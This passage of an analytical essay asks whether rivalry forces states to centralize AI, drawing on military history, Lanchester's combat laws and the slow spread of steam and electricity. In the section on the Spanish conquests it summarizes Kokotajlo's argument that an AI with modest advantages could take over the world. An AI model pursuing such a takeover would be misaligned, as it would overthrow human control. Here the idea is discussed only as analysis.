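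To test this, Milner and Solstad measured how fast nearly 160 countries took up twenty technologies, including railroads, telephones, tractors and electricity, between 1820 and 2008. For each technology they calculated the yearly growth in its use per person, and stopped counting once it became outdated, so that a country that replaced telegrams with telephones did not appear to be falling behind. They compared this growth with a standard index of how unequally states share population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use.

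Countries adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of one standard deviation in the concentration index, from 0.28 to 0.24, went with a rise in average adoption growth from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Sustained for 25 years, the slower rate would multiply a technology's use by about 2.8 and the faster one by about 3.9. Excluding televisions and cash machines, which are unlikely to help a country in a confrontation, made the relationship about 20% stronger. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way around.

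The main regression has 82,567 observations, but they contain less information than that many independent observations would, because every country has the same value of world concentration in a given year. Anything else that changed worldwide at the same time could produce a similar pattern. The result held when Milner and Solstad controlled for the Cold War, the years after each world war and the pace of invention. It also held when they removed steel and energy from the index, an important check because both depend on the technologies under study. They acknowledge that separating cause from effect at this scale will always be difficult. Growth in military spending by neighbors and great powers, a more direct measure of the threat to each country, had only a small effect.

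Sweden's railroads show more directly how fear can change policy. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament had rejected proposals for state-funded railroads, and private attempts had failed. Parliament agreed to pay for them soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles away. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railroads to fortifications. Their military use was already well known, so a greater sense of danger explains the change. By the early 1870s, railroads took almost 15% of government revenue. Sweden faced this pressure even though it had long since stopped being a great power.

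The Swedish government also centralized the work by giving a naval engineering officer, Nils Ericson, what one account calls "authoritarian powers" to plan and lead construction of the main lines. Yet private companies built other lines with the help of state loan guarantees, and one historian stresses that public control was not inevitable. The state had a practical reason to take charge because private investors had been unable to build the network. For AI, the equivalent question is whether dispersed firms and agencies can supply what the state needs. Milner and Solstad's statistics cannot be used to answer this because they cover the number of railroads and telephones but not who controlled them.

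Their theory also implies that the pressure is uneven. When a few countries are far ahead, others may see less point in spending heavily to catch up. If the United States or China took a wide lead in AI, it could therefore frighten the other into copying it while leaving many smaller states less inclined to try.

Evidence from before industrialization is consistent with societies copying their rivals' weapons under threat, but it does not measure how much this copying mattered. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) studied 46 military technologies in 373 societies over almost 10,000 years. It describes an "existential pressure" on societies to adopt weapons that had worked for their neighbors, such as horse-mounted warfare on the Eurasian steppe. World population, connections between regions, ironworking and horse riding all predicted more advanced weapons, while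 a society's own population, territory and sophistication of government mattered little. This weakly suggests that quite different kinds of government could use similar weapons, but the study did not record what happened to societies that lacked them.

### When the advantage is imaginary

Leaders respond to the advantage they think a rival has. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that the Soviets were also far ahead in intercontinental missiles. US intelligence agencies projected as many as 500 Soviet missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap." President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed. American U-2 spy planes had found no large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

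The missile gap in 1961 favored the United States. A US National Intelligence Estimate that September, which drew on photographs from the first spy satellites, put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the number was about four. The United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles on land and more missiles on submarines.

By then the fear had already changed American policy. The Eisenhower administration and Congress had sped up missile programs and arranged to place shorter-range missiles in Europe. After Sputnik, Congress also passed the Defense Reorganization Act of 1958, a modest step toward centralization that moved authority from the separate armed services to the secretary of defense. Eisenhower had other reasons for wanting the act, including the cost of rivalry between the services, but the Soviet threat made it easier to pass.

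Mistaken belief explains only part of the buildup. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. In March, Kennedy still asked Congress for money to double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. Campaign promises, military requests and manufacturers' interests all favored going ahead, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

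The buildup also gave Soviet leaders a real disadvantage to worry about. Many historians think Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American lead. The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead had helped put the United States ahead, and each government could then cite the other's weapons to justify its own.

Overestimating a rival can do harm even without a war, because a leader who centralizes to match an imaginary edge accepts all the drawbacks of centralizing and gets no extra security. Satellites could correct the American overestimate of Soviet missiles because launch sites were large, fixed and easy to count. An AI edge depends largely on software and on how well people use it, so leaders may find it harder to discover that they have overestimated a rival.

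## How opponents offset better weapons, and when they could not

An army with better weapons can lose to one that has more soldiers or has learned to avoid those weapons. For rivalry to compel centralization, AI's advantage must decide contests and outlast rivals' countermeasures. A countermeasure is a weapon, tactic or organizational change that reduces an advantage without copying it. Over the centuries, many armies facing better-armed opponents found countermeasures within months, but others were defeated before they could.

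### Quality against numbers

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how two forces wear each other down. If everyone on each side can aim at anyone on the other, an army that doubles its numbers fires twice as many shots, and each of its soldiers faces half as much enemy fire. Doubling the quality of its weapons brings only the first of these gains.

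MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the result in a few lines. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units, and let r and g be how many enemies one unit of each color destroys in a given time. Losses then follow

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

rR² − gG² = constant

The left side of the equation keeps its sign throughout the battle, so the army that starts with the larger value of quality × numbers² still has units when the other has none. This is the square law. In MacKay's example, the greens are three times as effective, but the reds win because they are twice as numerous and 2² is more than 3.

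Lanchester's linear law covers fights in which a force's strength is its quality times its numbers. This applies when soldiers duel one on one, because the extra ones have to wait their turn, and when gunners fire blindly into an area, because a larger force gives them more people to hit. Under this law, the greens win.

Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the research organization RAND apply these ideas to AI in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). One of their examples, which ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts, is the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War that was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Under the square law, Mustangs would have canceled that advantage by outnumbering the jets three to one. The RAND analysts think a ninefold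 advantage is about as large as any side can get against a sophisticated opponent.

In their other example, 950 cheap drones fight 300 aircraft that are each nine times as lethal. Under the square law, the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, and the aircraft's is 9 × 300², or 810,000. If both sides fought to the end, about 300 drones would remain and no aircraft. Under the linear law, the aircraft would win with a strength of 2,700 against 950, and about 190 of them would survive.

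MacKay gives a reason to expect results closer to the linear law when a few superior units face many weaker ones. The superior units never run short of targets, while most of the weaker ones can't get into position to fire. If we put RAND's numbers into MacKay's equations for this situation, only about 230 drones remain when half the aircraft are gone, too few for the drones to win under either law. MacKay had a much larger numerical gap in mind than three to one, so the equations probably overstate the aircraft's advantage here.

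Both laws also leave out luck, so with equal numbers, a side whose weapons are 1.2 times as good always wins a fight to the finish. It has 41% of its units left under the square law and 17% under the linear law. This certainty corresponds to an infinite m in the contest function. Yet a holdout could cancel the same edge with 10% more units under the square law, or 20% more under the linear law.

### How well the laws fit real battles

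Nine studies between 1977 and the mid-2000s tested Lanchester's equations on historical land combat, and none could establish the square law, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016). The institute had developed the data for all nine, so an error in its records could have affected several. One of the nine, *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004), used daily losses from two large Second World War battles. With suitable coefficients, the square, linear and logarithmic laws fit about equally, and none fit particularly well.

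The square law does better at Iwo Jima, the Japanese island that American forces captured in 1945. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data* (Stymfal, 2022) found that it explains 99.4% of the variation in the number of American troops still in action. The linear law explains 90%, and a wide range of other equations explain more than 99%. Many curves can fit a troop count that mostly declines from day to day, so a close fit is weak support for any one of them.

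The coefficients from Iwo Jima imply that each Japanese soldier, fighting from tunnels and bunkers, caused losses about five times as fast as each American did. But the Americans committed 73,000 troops against about 21,500. Under the square law, that 3.4-to-1 advantage in numbers outweighs up to an elevenfold advantage in each soldier's effectiveness.

The evidence from air combat, which matters most for RAND's examples, goes against the square law. If the law held, a side that increased its share of the planes in the air would also improve its ratio of kills to losses. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, tested this with daily records of the 1940 air campaign and found no significant link between the ratio of forces and the ratio of losses. Eleven weeks of noisy data can't rule out a modest effect, but an effect as strong as the square law predicts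 should have been easier to see.

Lanchester believed that modern firearms had moved warfare from the linear law to the square law. The Dupuy Institute compared battles from 1600 to 1900 with battles from 1904 to 1991 and found no significant change in how the ratio of forces related to the ratio of losses. It also found that the ratio of forces was a poor predictor of who won in two other sets of battles, one from the Second World War.

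Analysts have also let the data choose the power to which numbers should be raised. The answers vary enormously from battle to battle. MacKay reports one analysis of many battles whose exponents imply a power of 0.7, so that numbers would matter less than quality. The number of drones needed to match RAND's 300 superior aircraft depends heavily on this choice:

| Power applied to numbers | Numbers that offset a ninefold edge | Drones needed against 300 aircraft |
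|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 3 times | 900 |
| 1 (linear law) | 9 times | 2,700 |
| 0.7 | 23 times | about 6,900 |

Cost makes the choice between the square and linear laws even more important. RAND estimates, according to ScienceBlog, that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter. If the 300 superior aircraft cost as much as J-20s, the same money would buy 1,410 drones. That is more than enough under the square law but only about half of what the linear law requires. A holdout might be able to offset an AI advantage with a larger number of cheaper weapons, but the historical evidence is too weak for it to count on that.

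### Spreading out

Soldiers have also offset better weapons by making themselves harder to hit. Trevor Dupuy, a US Army officer and military historian, studied this for the Army in 1964 and later in *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980). He scored each weapon by its rate of fire, range, accuracy, reliability and the number of people it could hit if they stood packed together. Hand-to-hand weapons such as swords scored 23, the US Army's 1903 rifle 495, and a Second World War machine gun about 5,000. A cannon of Napoleon's time scored 940, and a 105-millimeter howitzer of the Second World War about 657,000.

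Over the same centuries, armies spread out. Dupuy's figures for the average ground per soldier in a deployed force are:

| Period | Square meters per soldier |
|---|---|
| Antiquity | 10 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 200 |
| First World War | 2,475 |
| Second World War | 27,500 |
| Arab-Israeli war of 1973 | 40,000 |

From Napoleon's time to the Second World War, a field gun's lethality score rose about 700-fold, while the ground per soldier rose nearly 140-fold. Blind fire into an area hits soldiers in proportion to how densely they occupy it, so dispersion alone would have reduced the gun's 700-fold gain to about fivefold. The Dupuy Institute recounts that the average daily casualty rate in battle has fallen since 1600, with some exceptions in the nineteenth century, even though weapons became far more lethal. Dupuy's main explanation was that people changed how they fought.

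The scores depend on many judgments, so the ratios are rough. The fall in daily casualties also overstates how much safer soldiers became, because a battle that once lasted a day could last months by 1916. Dispersion also made soldiers harder to command. Soldiers hundreds of meters apart can't follow a shouted order, so in this case adapting to deadlier weapons required armies to give junior leaders more power to make decisions.

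Dupuy's pattern may not hold much longer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beast in the Machine* objects that Dupuy did not anticipate precision-guided weapons, which could raise lethality another 100 to 1,000 times. To offset even a hundredfold increase by spreading out alone, an army would need four square kilometers per soldier, so a force of 100,000 would cover more ground than Germany. Armies would have to rely more on hiding, decoys, armor or defenses that shoot down incoming weapons.

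Robots could also reverse the trend by letting armies mass their forces again. Dupuy thought soldiers dispersed mainly out of fear, and the Dupuy Institute points out that robots feel no fear and that armies can afford to lose cheap ones.

Dupuy could name only six tactical systems, from Alexander the Great's to the German blitzkrieg of 1940, in which weapons and tactics matched so well that an army won decisively with few losses. Opponents learned to counter the blitzkrieg within about three years. At Kursk in July 1943, Soviet troops waited behind deep belts of mines and anti-tank guns. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (Das, 2019) puts the losses at Prokhorovka, the battle's climax, at 414 Soviet tanks and 98 German ones. The German offensive failed even though the army destroyed about four tanks there for each one it lost.

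### Skill against technology

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the strongest modern case that technology matters less than how armies use it. *Military Power* (2004) sorts explanations of victory into numbers, technology and "force employment," meaning the tactics and doctrine an army uses. Biddle argues that by 1918 the best armies had learned to survive modern firepower by fighting in a way the book calls the modern system. Attackers move in small groups from cover to cover while other troops fire at the defenders to keep them from shooting back. Defenders hide, hold positions many kilometers deep and keep reserves for a counterattack.

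Biddle chose two of the book's main cases because the usual theories predict the wrong result for them. In March 1918, when trenches and machine guns favored the defense, German infantry broke through British lines in France with no great advantage in numbers and hardly any tanks, and advanced up to 40 miles in two weeks. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, the British attacked near Caen with more than 1,000 tanks, control of the air and a huge bombardment. The tanks ran ahead of their infantry into a deep, well-hidden German defense. The British gained about seven miles, lost hundreds of tanks and did not break through.

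Biddle still thinks technology matters, and neither case shows otherwise. He argues that better weapons do more and more damage to exposed troops but much less to troops who know how to avoid exposure. The same AI system might therefore give an army a small edge over one opponent and a very large edge over another. A holdout could reduce its rival's edge by training its soldiers better, without changing who controls its AI.

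This is hard to turn into a forecast, however. Analysts can usually tell how well an army employs its forces only after watching it fight, and they may infer skill from victory. Biddle acknowledges that predictions based on tactics, morale and leadership have had a poor record too, as the Dupuy Institute notes. Leaders deciding whether to centralize could easily overrate their own army and conclude that they can safely hold out.

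### Poison gas and the mask

On April 22, 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas toward the French lines. Unprotected soldiers fled or suffocated, and a gap of about four miles opened in the front. The German command had treated the attack largely as an experiment and had few reserves ready to send through the gap.

Two days later, a second cloud reached Canadian troops, some of whom held their positions by breathing through wet cloths. By early July, Britain had supplied all its soldiers in France with chemically treated hoods, and in September it ended Germany's five-month monopoly by using chlorine at Loos. When Germany turned to phosgene, a deadlier gas, in December 1915, the British had already treated their hoods to resist it.

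Gas remained useful, but mostly for wounding and exhausting soldiers. From July 1917, Germany used mustard gas, which burned skin that a mask did not cover. The American chemical officer Augustin Prentiss estimated in 1937 that gas injured about 1.3 million people in the war and killed about 90,000 of them. Those deaths were roughly 1% of all military deaths. Among American troops, who arrived after good masks existed, gas caused more than a quarter of casualties, but only about 2% of those it injured died.

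Protection against gas did not spread evenly. Prentiss estimated that 12% of Russia's gas casualties died, compared with about 4% of Britain's. The Russian figures are uncertain, but Russia was slow to supply effective masks. In 1935 and 1936, Italy sprayed mustard gas from aircraft on Ethiopian soldiers, many of whom fought barefoot and had no masks. Gas still gave Italy a serious advantage twenty years after Ypres because Ethiopia could not get the countermeasures that both sides had used on the Western Front.

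### Omdurman and Adwa

On September 2, 1898, outside Omdurman in Sudan, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 26,000 fought about 52,000 followers of the Mahdist state, which had ruled most of the country since 1885. The British commander, Herbert Kitchener, had modern rifles, dozens of Maxim machine guns, artillery and gunboats on the Nile. The Mahdists attacked across open ground in daylight. About 11,000 of them died, more than 200 for each of Kitchener's 48 dead.

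Under the square law, twice the numbers would have offset a fourfold advantage in quality, and Kitchener's was clearly far greater. The Mahdists owned thousands of rifles, but most were old, and their workshops made poor ammunition. They also fought in a way that suited Kitchener's weapons. But when the 21st Lancers, a British cavalry regiment, charged a ravine and found more than 2,000 Mahdists hidden in it, 21 lancers died within minutes, nearly half of the deaths in Kitchener's army that day.

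Italy had tried something similar in Ethiopia two years earlier. On March 1, 1896, about 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops with 56 guns advanced on the camp of Emperor Menelik II near Adwa. Menelik had about 100,000 soldiers, most of them armed with rifles, and several dozen artillery pieces. He had spent years buying weapons from French and Russian suppliers and from Italy itself, which had hoped to make Ethiopia a client state.

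The Italian brigades lost contact with each other during a night march with a bad map. MacKay calculates that if the outnumbered greens in the earlier example could fight the two halves of the red force one after the other, they would win with nearly 60% of their units left. At Adwa, the Ethiopians had more soldiers and also caught their enemy divided. About 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side died and some 3,000 were captured. Nearly as many Ethiopians may have died, but Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence that October.

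The two battles took place within three years of each other, in the same part of Africa, against European-led armies with similar weapons. Ethiopia could buy rifles abroad, and rival European powers had reasons to sell them. The Mahdists had few suppliers, and although they had thirteen years to prepare after capturing Khartoum in 1885, time alone was not enough for them to catch up. Ethiopia also had twice as many soldiers at Adwa as the Mahdists had at Omdurman and faced a smaller army, so its rifles explain only part of the difference in outcome.

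### The Spanish conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses older conquests by small forces to argue that an edge can be decisive without being enormous. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Kokotajlo argues that the Europeans' technology was better but not hugely better, and that experience and cunning diplomacy supplied much of the rest of their advantage. An AI with modest advantages of the same kinds might therefore take over a much larger world.

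Critics pointed to disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor. Another epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father and set off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo's third case weakens this objection. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa for Portugal in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, the second with little more than 1,000 men. His opponents had guns of their own and no special vulnerability to European diseases. But he captured ports that ships could supply and defend, a much smaller conquest than an empire.

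Allies mattered at least as much as steel or horses. Tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers fought beside Cortés in the final siege, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Without enough allies, the Spanish were vulnerable, and hundreds of Spaniards died in a single night when they fled the Aztec capital in the summer of 1520. Counting only the Spaniards therefore greatly exaggerates how much their weapons achieved.

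The defenders also learned to counter Spanish advantages. During the siege, Aztec fighters drove stakes into the lake bed to trap Spanish boats. In 1536, Inca forces destroyed several relief columns by rolling boulders down on them in mountain passes, where horses were little use. An independent Inca state survived in the forests until 1572. In southern Chile, the Mapuche took up horses and long pikes, drove the Spanish out of their settlements around 1600, and stayed independent until the late nineteenth century. The Mapuche had half a century of war in which to adapt, whereas Pizarro's men captured Atahualpa the day after they reached Cajamarca.

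Kokotajlo's cases give a state deciding whether to centralize its AI a reason not to dismiss a rival's moderate advantage. They also suggest that such an advantage is most dangerous to a country whose internal enemies or resentful neighbors would join the attacker. Centralizing could increase that danger if it turned part of the population against the government.

### The Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is the most important modern example of an overwhelming edge. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies and thousands of Soviet-designed tanks. After more than five weeks of bombing, the ground forces of a US-led coalition defeated it in 100 hours. About 240 of the coalition's nearly 800,000 troops died in combat, or roughly one in 3,000. Biddle calculated in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967 was more than ten times as high.

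Many Americans credited technology. The United States had developed stealth aircraft, guided bombs and better sensors to fight the Soviet army in Germany, and this technology worked very well in the desert. According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy was among the few who gave equal credit to the superior effectiveness of American troops.

Biddle tested the technological explanation by comparing coalition units with each other. Two US Marine divisions fought largely with thinly armored vehicles and M60 tanks of a 1960s design, yet their losses were about as low as those of Army divisions with the newest tanks. Iraqi crews made basic mistakes. Many piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which revealed their positions to the Americans and did not stop shells. They also often failed to post guards far enough forward to warn of an attack.

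Biddle also drew on computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry destroyed an Iraqi armored force with hardly any losses. American losses rose sharply when analysts reran the battle with less American technology or with Iraqi defenders who had prepared properly. Biddle concluded that the lopsided result required both advanced technology and a large gap in skill, since each made the other more damaging. This evidence depends on the simulations' assumptions, but the Marines' record also supports his conclusion.

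Later opponents of the United States learned from Iraq's defeat. During NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian troops in Kosovo hid their vehicles and built decoys, and most of their armor survived. Yugoslavia gave up Kosovo anyway, partly because NATO was also bombing bridges and power stations, which nobody could hide.

### What the lopsided cases have in common

The cases vary in what the weaker side had available:

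| Case | Access to similar weapons or protection | Time to adapt | Other important conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas on the Western Front | Masks within months, gas within five months | Years of stalemate | Germany had few reserves ready |
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Almost none | Two years | Spain had many local allies, and smallpox spread |
| Adwa, 1896 | Rifles and artillery from abroad | Years | Ethiopia had far more soldiers |
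| Omdurman, 1898 | Old rifles, poor ammunition | Thirteen years | Mahdists attacked over open ground |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Older tanks and missiles | Five months before the bombing began | Iraq's troops were badly trained |

No single condition explains all five cases. The Mahdists had plenty of time but few suppliers, while Iraq had plenty of weapons but too little skill. The Aztecs adapted quickly, but they faced an epidemic and were fighting their neighbors as well as the Spanish. The worst defeats happened when a state had several weaknesses at once, so fixing even one might have made its defeat much less severe.

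A middle-sized country that can buy fairly recent AI, train its forces well and call on allies is much better placed than the Mahdists were. Its greatest weakness may be a lack of time to respond. Britain could fit its army with gas hoods in ten weeks because the trenches barely moved and the chemistry was simple. If a rival's AI could disable a country's defenses in the first days of a war, the country would have to develop countermeasures beforehand, against methods it might never have seen.

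These cases are also a biased sample. People remember Omdurman because its losses were so uneven, and Adwa because the result surprised Europe. The Dupuy Institute says that in most wars neither side had a clear technological advantage, and such wars rarely appear in arguments about technology. Dupuy's list of six tactical systems is similarly biased because it includes only systems that won.

Failed conquests are easy to overlook too. In 1528, the Spanish commander Pánfilo de Narváez marched inland from the coast of Florida with about 300 men, who had much the same weapons as those of Cortés. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. In 1883, the Mahdists themselves had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 that had a British commander and modern rifles and artillery. At Isandlwana in January 1879, some 20,000 Zulus, most armed with spears, killed about 1,300 soldiers of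 a British force that had modern rifles. Less than six months later, the British formed a tight square at Ulundi, added Gatling guns, and broke the Zulu army, with about a dozen of their own men killed.

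## How slowly advantages arrive and how fast they spread

A holdout that can't offset a rival's advantage may still be able to wait for it to spread. Two delays decide whether waiting works. The adopter needs time to turn an invention into military or economic power, and its rivals need time to get the invention and do the same. Suppose the adopter needs *a* years to put an invention to use, while a rival gets it *g* years later and then needs *b* years. The adopter has an edge for

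g + b − a years

If a rival gets an AI model seven months late and both armies need five years to absorb it, the edge lasts seven months. If the rival's army needs only four years, the rival has a working system five months earlier.

A brief edge puts much less pressure on a holdout than a lasting one. In the earlier example, with a 2% risk of war each year, an edge of 2 and m at 4, a holdout could justify giving up as much as about 18% of what it would lose in a defeat to match its rival for 25 years. If the edge lasts five years, that limit falls to about 4%, and if it lasts seven months, to about 0.5%. But a government that knows its lead will expire has a reason to use it quickly. If that raised the chance of war during the seven months to 30%, the limit would be about 13%.

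### Why factories waited for electricity

Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, and within a few years electric motors were driving factory machinery. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*), while steam engines still supplied around 80% (Devine, 1983).

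The economic historian Paul David studied this delay as a guide to the slow payoff from computers. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, place electricity's main payoff in the 1920s, when its share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. For about three decades, American manufacturing productivity (output relative to labor and capital) had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

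Factory owners had waited because electricity paid little until they rebuilt their factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, which left the layout unchanged. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-story factories, and stop one department without stopping the rest. But few would tear down a serviceable steam plant to do this, and electricity from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914.

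Electricity probably doesn't explain the whole surge. The end of mass immigration had pushed industrial wages 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, and David and Wright argue that this changed how firms hired and kept workers. They also describe how electrification centralized generation in large power stations under regional holding companies, while dispersing power within factories to individual machines. Workers, they find, gained more room to use their own judgment.

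### How large the gains from steam and railroads were

Steam took even longer than electricity. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, but *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) finds that steam contributed most to British growth after 1850. Crafts adds the growth from each worker having more steam power to the growth from that power becoming cheaper. From 1870 to 1910, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and income from engines was about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper power added 0.05 points and railways 0.07, for a total of 0.21.

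Compounding these contributions gives a rough edge for an economy with steam over the same economy without it:

| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker, per year | Edge by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01% | 1.00 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02% | 1.01 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20% | 1.05 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38% | 1.13 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21% | 1.23 |

Early steam engines burned too much coal to replace water wheels in most places. Engines before Watt's needed 30 pounds of coal for work that his did with about 12.5, and high-pressure engines cut that to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. Steam did not match water as a source of British power until 1830.

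An edge of 1.23 after 150 years seems small for the technology most people associate with the Industrial Revolution. The estimate leaves out steamships and some indirect benefits, such as factories clustering together. But this kind of accounting tends to exaggerate the edge, because it treats the money spent on engines as if it would otherwise have earned nothing.

Steam changed military power before it made economies much more productive. When Perry's steamships reached Japan in 1853, steam had raised output per worker by only about 5% even in Britain. A rival's AI could likewise threaten a holdout through one or two weapons long before it made the rival's whole economy much more productive.

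The size of the edge railroads gave depends on the alternative. In the 1960s, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what it would have cost the United States in 1890 to move the same goods between the same places without railroads. According to *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), he put the extra cost of freight at no more than 4.7% of national output, an edge of about 1.05. Canals could have carried much of the traffic, and Fogel planned 5,000 miles of extra canals that would have been worth digging. If horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, the extra cost would have exceeded a third of national income, which implies an edge of at least 1.5.

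Fogel's estimate has many critics. It leaves out passengers, and David objected that cheap transport let other industries grow to a more efficient size, which Fogel's method could not capture. A 2019 estimate that allows for such gains, reported by the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2020), is much higher. By that estimate, US output in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railroads, an edge of 1.33.

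Fogel also pointed out that a technology can take over a market even if it is only slightly better than what it replaced, so wide adoption is weak evidence of a large advantage.

### How electricity reached armies and navies

Armed forces were slow to use electricity too. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) treat it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads into many uses, and pays off fully only when other things change around it. They argue that such a technology strengthens armed forces through many small improvements and through more productive industry, and that both take decades.

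Electricity gave navies and armies searchlights, telephones, radio and better aiming for heavy guns, but even the leading militaries did not adopt the main electrical innovations widely until just before the First World War. Observers at the time expected electric weapons. In 1911, an American magazine imagined a war in 1950 in which invisible currents blew up ammunition stores from afar.

Some of the delay came from people protecting their own authority. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their command of their own ships. A captain with a radio could receive orders from an admiral far away, so the officers were in effect resisting centralization. The delay did the United States little harm because the country fought no major naval war in those years.

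Russia suffered much more for falling behind. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few telegraph machines. The Germans intercepted detailed Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this. It trained scientists, subsidized firms and tested new equipment, and its electric naval mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies. It imported transformers and measuring instruments, and its factories could not replace them when war cut off the supply. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

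Russia was also poorer than Britain overall, which might explain the gap without any special role for electricity. Ding and Dafoe check this by looking at submarines, a narrower technology from the same years. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first submarine designed to lay mines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships, and one class of Russian submarines sank eight. Russia came closer to Britain in submarines than in electricity, but these numbers are small and the comparison covers only two countries.

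Submarines also spread faster. The US Navy introduced what historians generally consider the first modern one in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. An AI system built for one military task might spread about that fast, while reorganizing a whole army around AI might take much longer.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that if AI followed electricity's timeline, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That date is probably too late. Crafts estimates that steam's large gains came about 80 years after Watt's engine, but electricity's came only about 40 years after the first power stations. He also estimates that computers were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to US growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. If the delay halved again,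 to about 20 years, AI's large gains would come in the early 2030s. That guess rests on very few cases, but it fits them at least as well as assuming that AI will repeat electricity's schedule. AI also reaches most users over networks and computers they already have, whereas electricity required new wires, motors and buildings.

### What makes an innovation hard to copy

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the spread of military innovations by two requirements, money and organizational change. An innovation spreads slowly if each unit is expensive, or if using it well means changing what an armed force thinks its job is and which of its officers have the most status. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies this "adoption capacity" theory to AI. Course slides by Lin-Greenberg, in *Emerging Technology + International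 Security*, lay out the possible combinations with examples:

| | Little organizational change | Much organizational change |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Spreads fast: chemical weapons | Medium speed, threatens established powers: blitzkrieg |
| High cost | Medium speed, favors established powers: nuclear weapons | Spreads slowly, long advantage: aircraft carriers |

On this theory, the first adopter gains power in proportion to how long it has the innovation to itself. Later adopters face lower barriers because they can learn from the first, and they may end up slightly ahead of it. Poison gas fits the theory well, since Britain used it against Germany five months after Germany introduced it.

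Aircraft carriers are the opposite extreme, and they also show that inventing something doesn't guarantee an edge. The British navy built the first one in 1918 but valued battleships most, so it mainly used carrier aircraft to spot targets for the battleships' guns. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields that could strike on their own. The Soviet Union spent decades trying to copy this and failed. In the formula's terms, Britain had a head start in *g* and lost it because *a* was so long.

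Railroads, rifles and the telegraph reached every country in Europe around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century. Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct large armies quickly, and other states then reorganized to do the same. Railroads had spread fast because businesses wanted them, and Horowitz expects commercially useful AI to spread the same way.

AI fits more than one cell of the table. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but anyone with a copy can run it with far less. Some uses also require little reorganization. Project Maven, a US military program to analyze drone video automatically, threatened nobody's career, but replacing crewed fighter jets with swarms of cheap drones would threaten the pilots who run the US Air Force. Horowitz says the military failed to fund the X-47B, a promising experimental drone that could land itself on a carrier,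 partly for this sort of reason.

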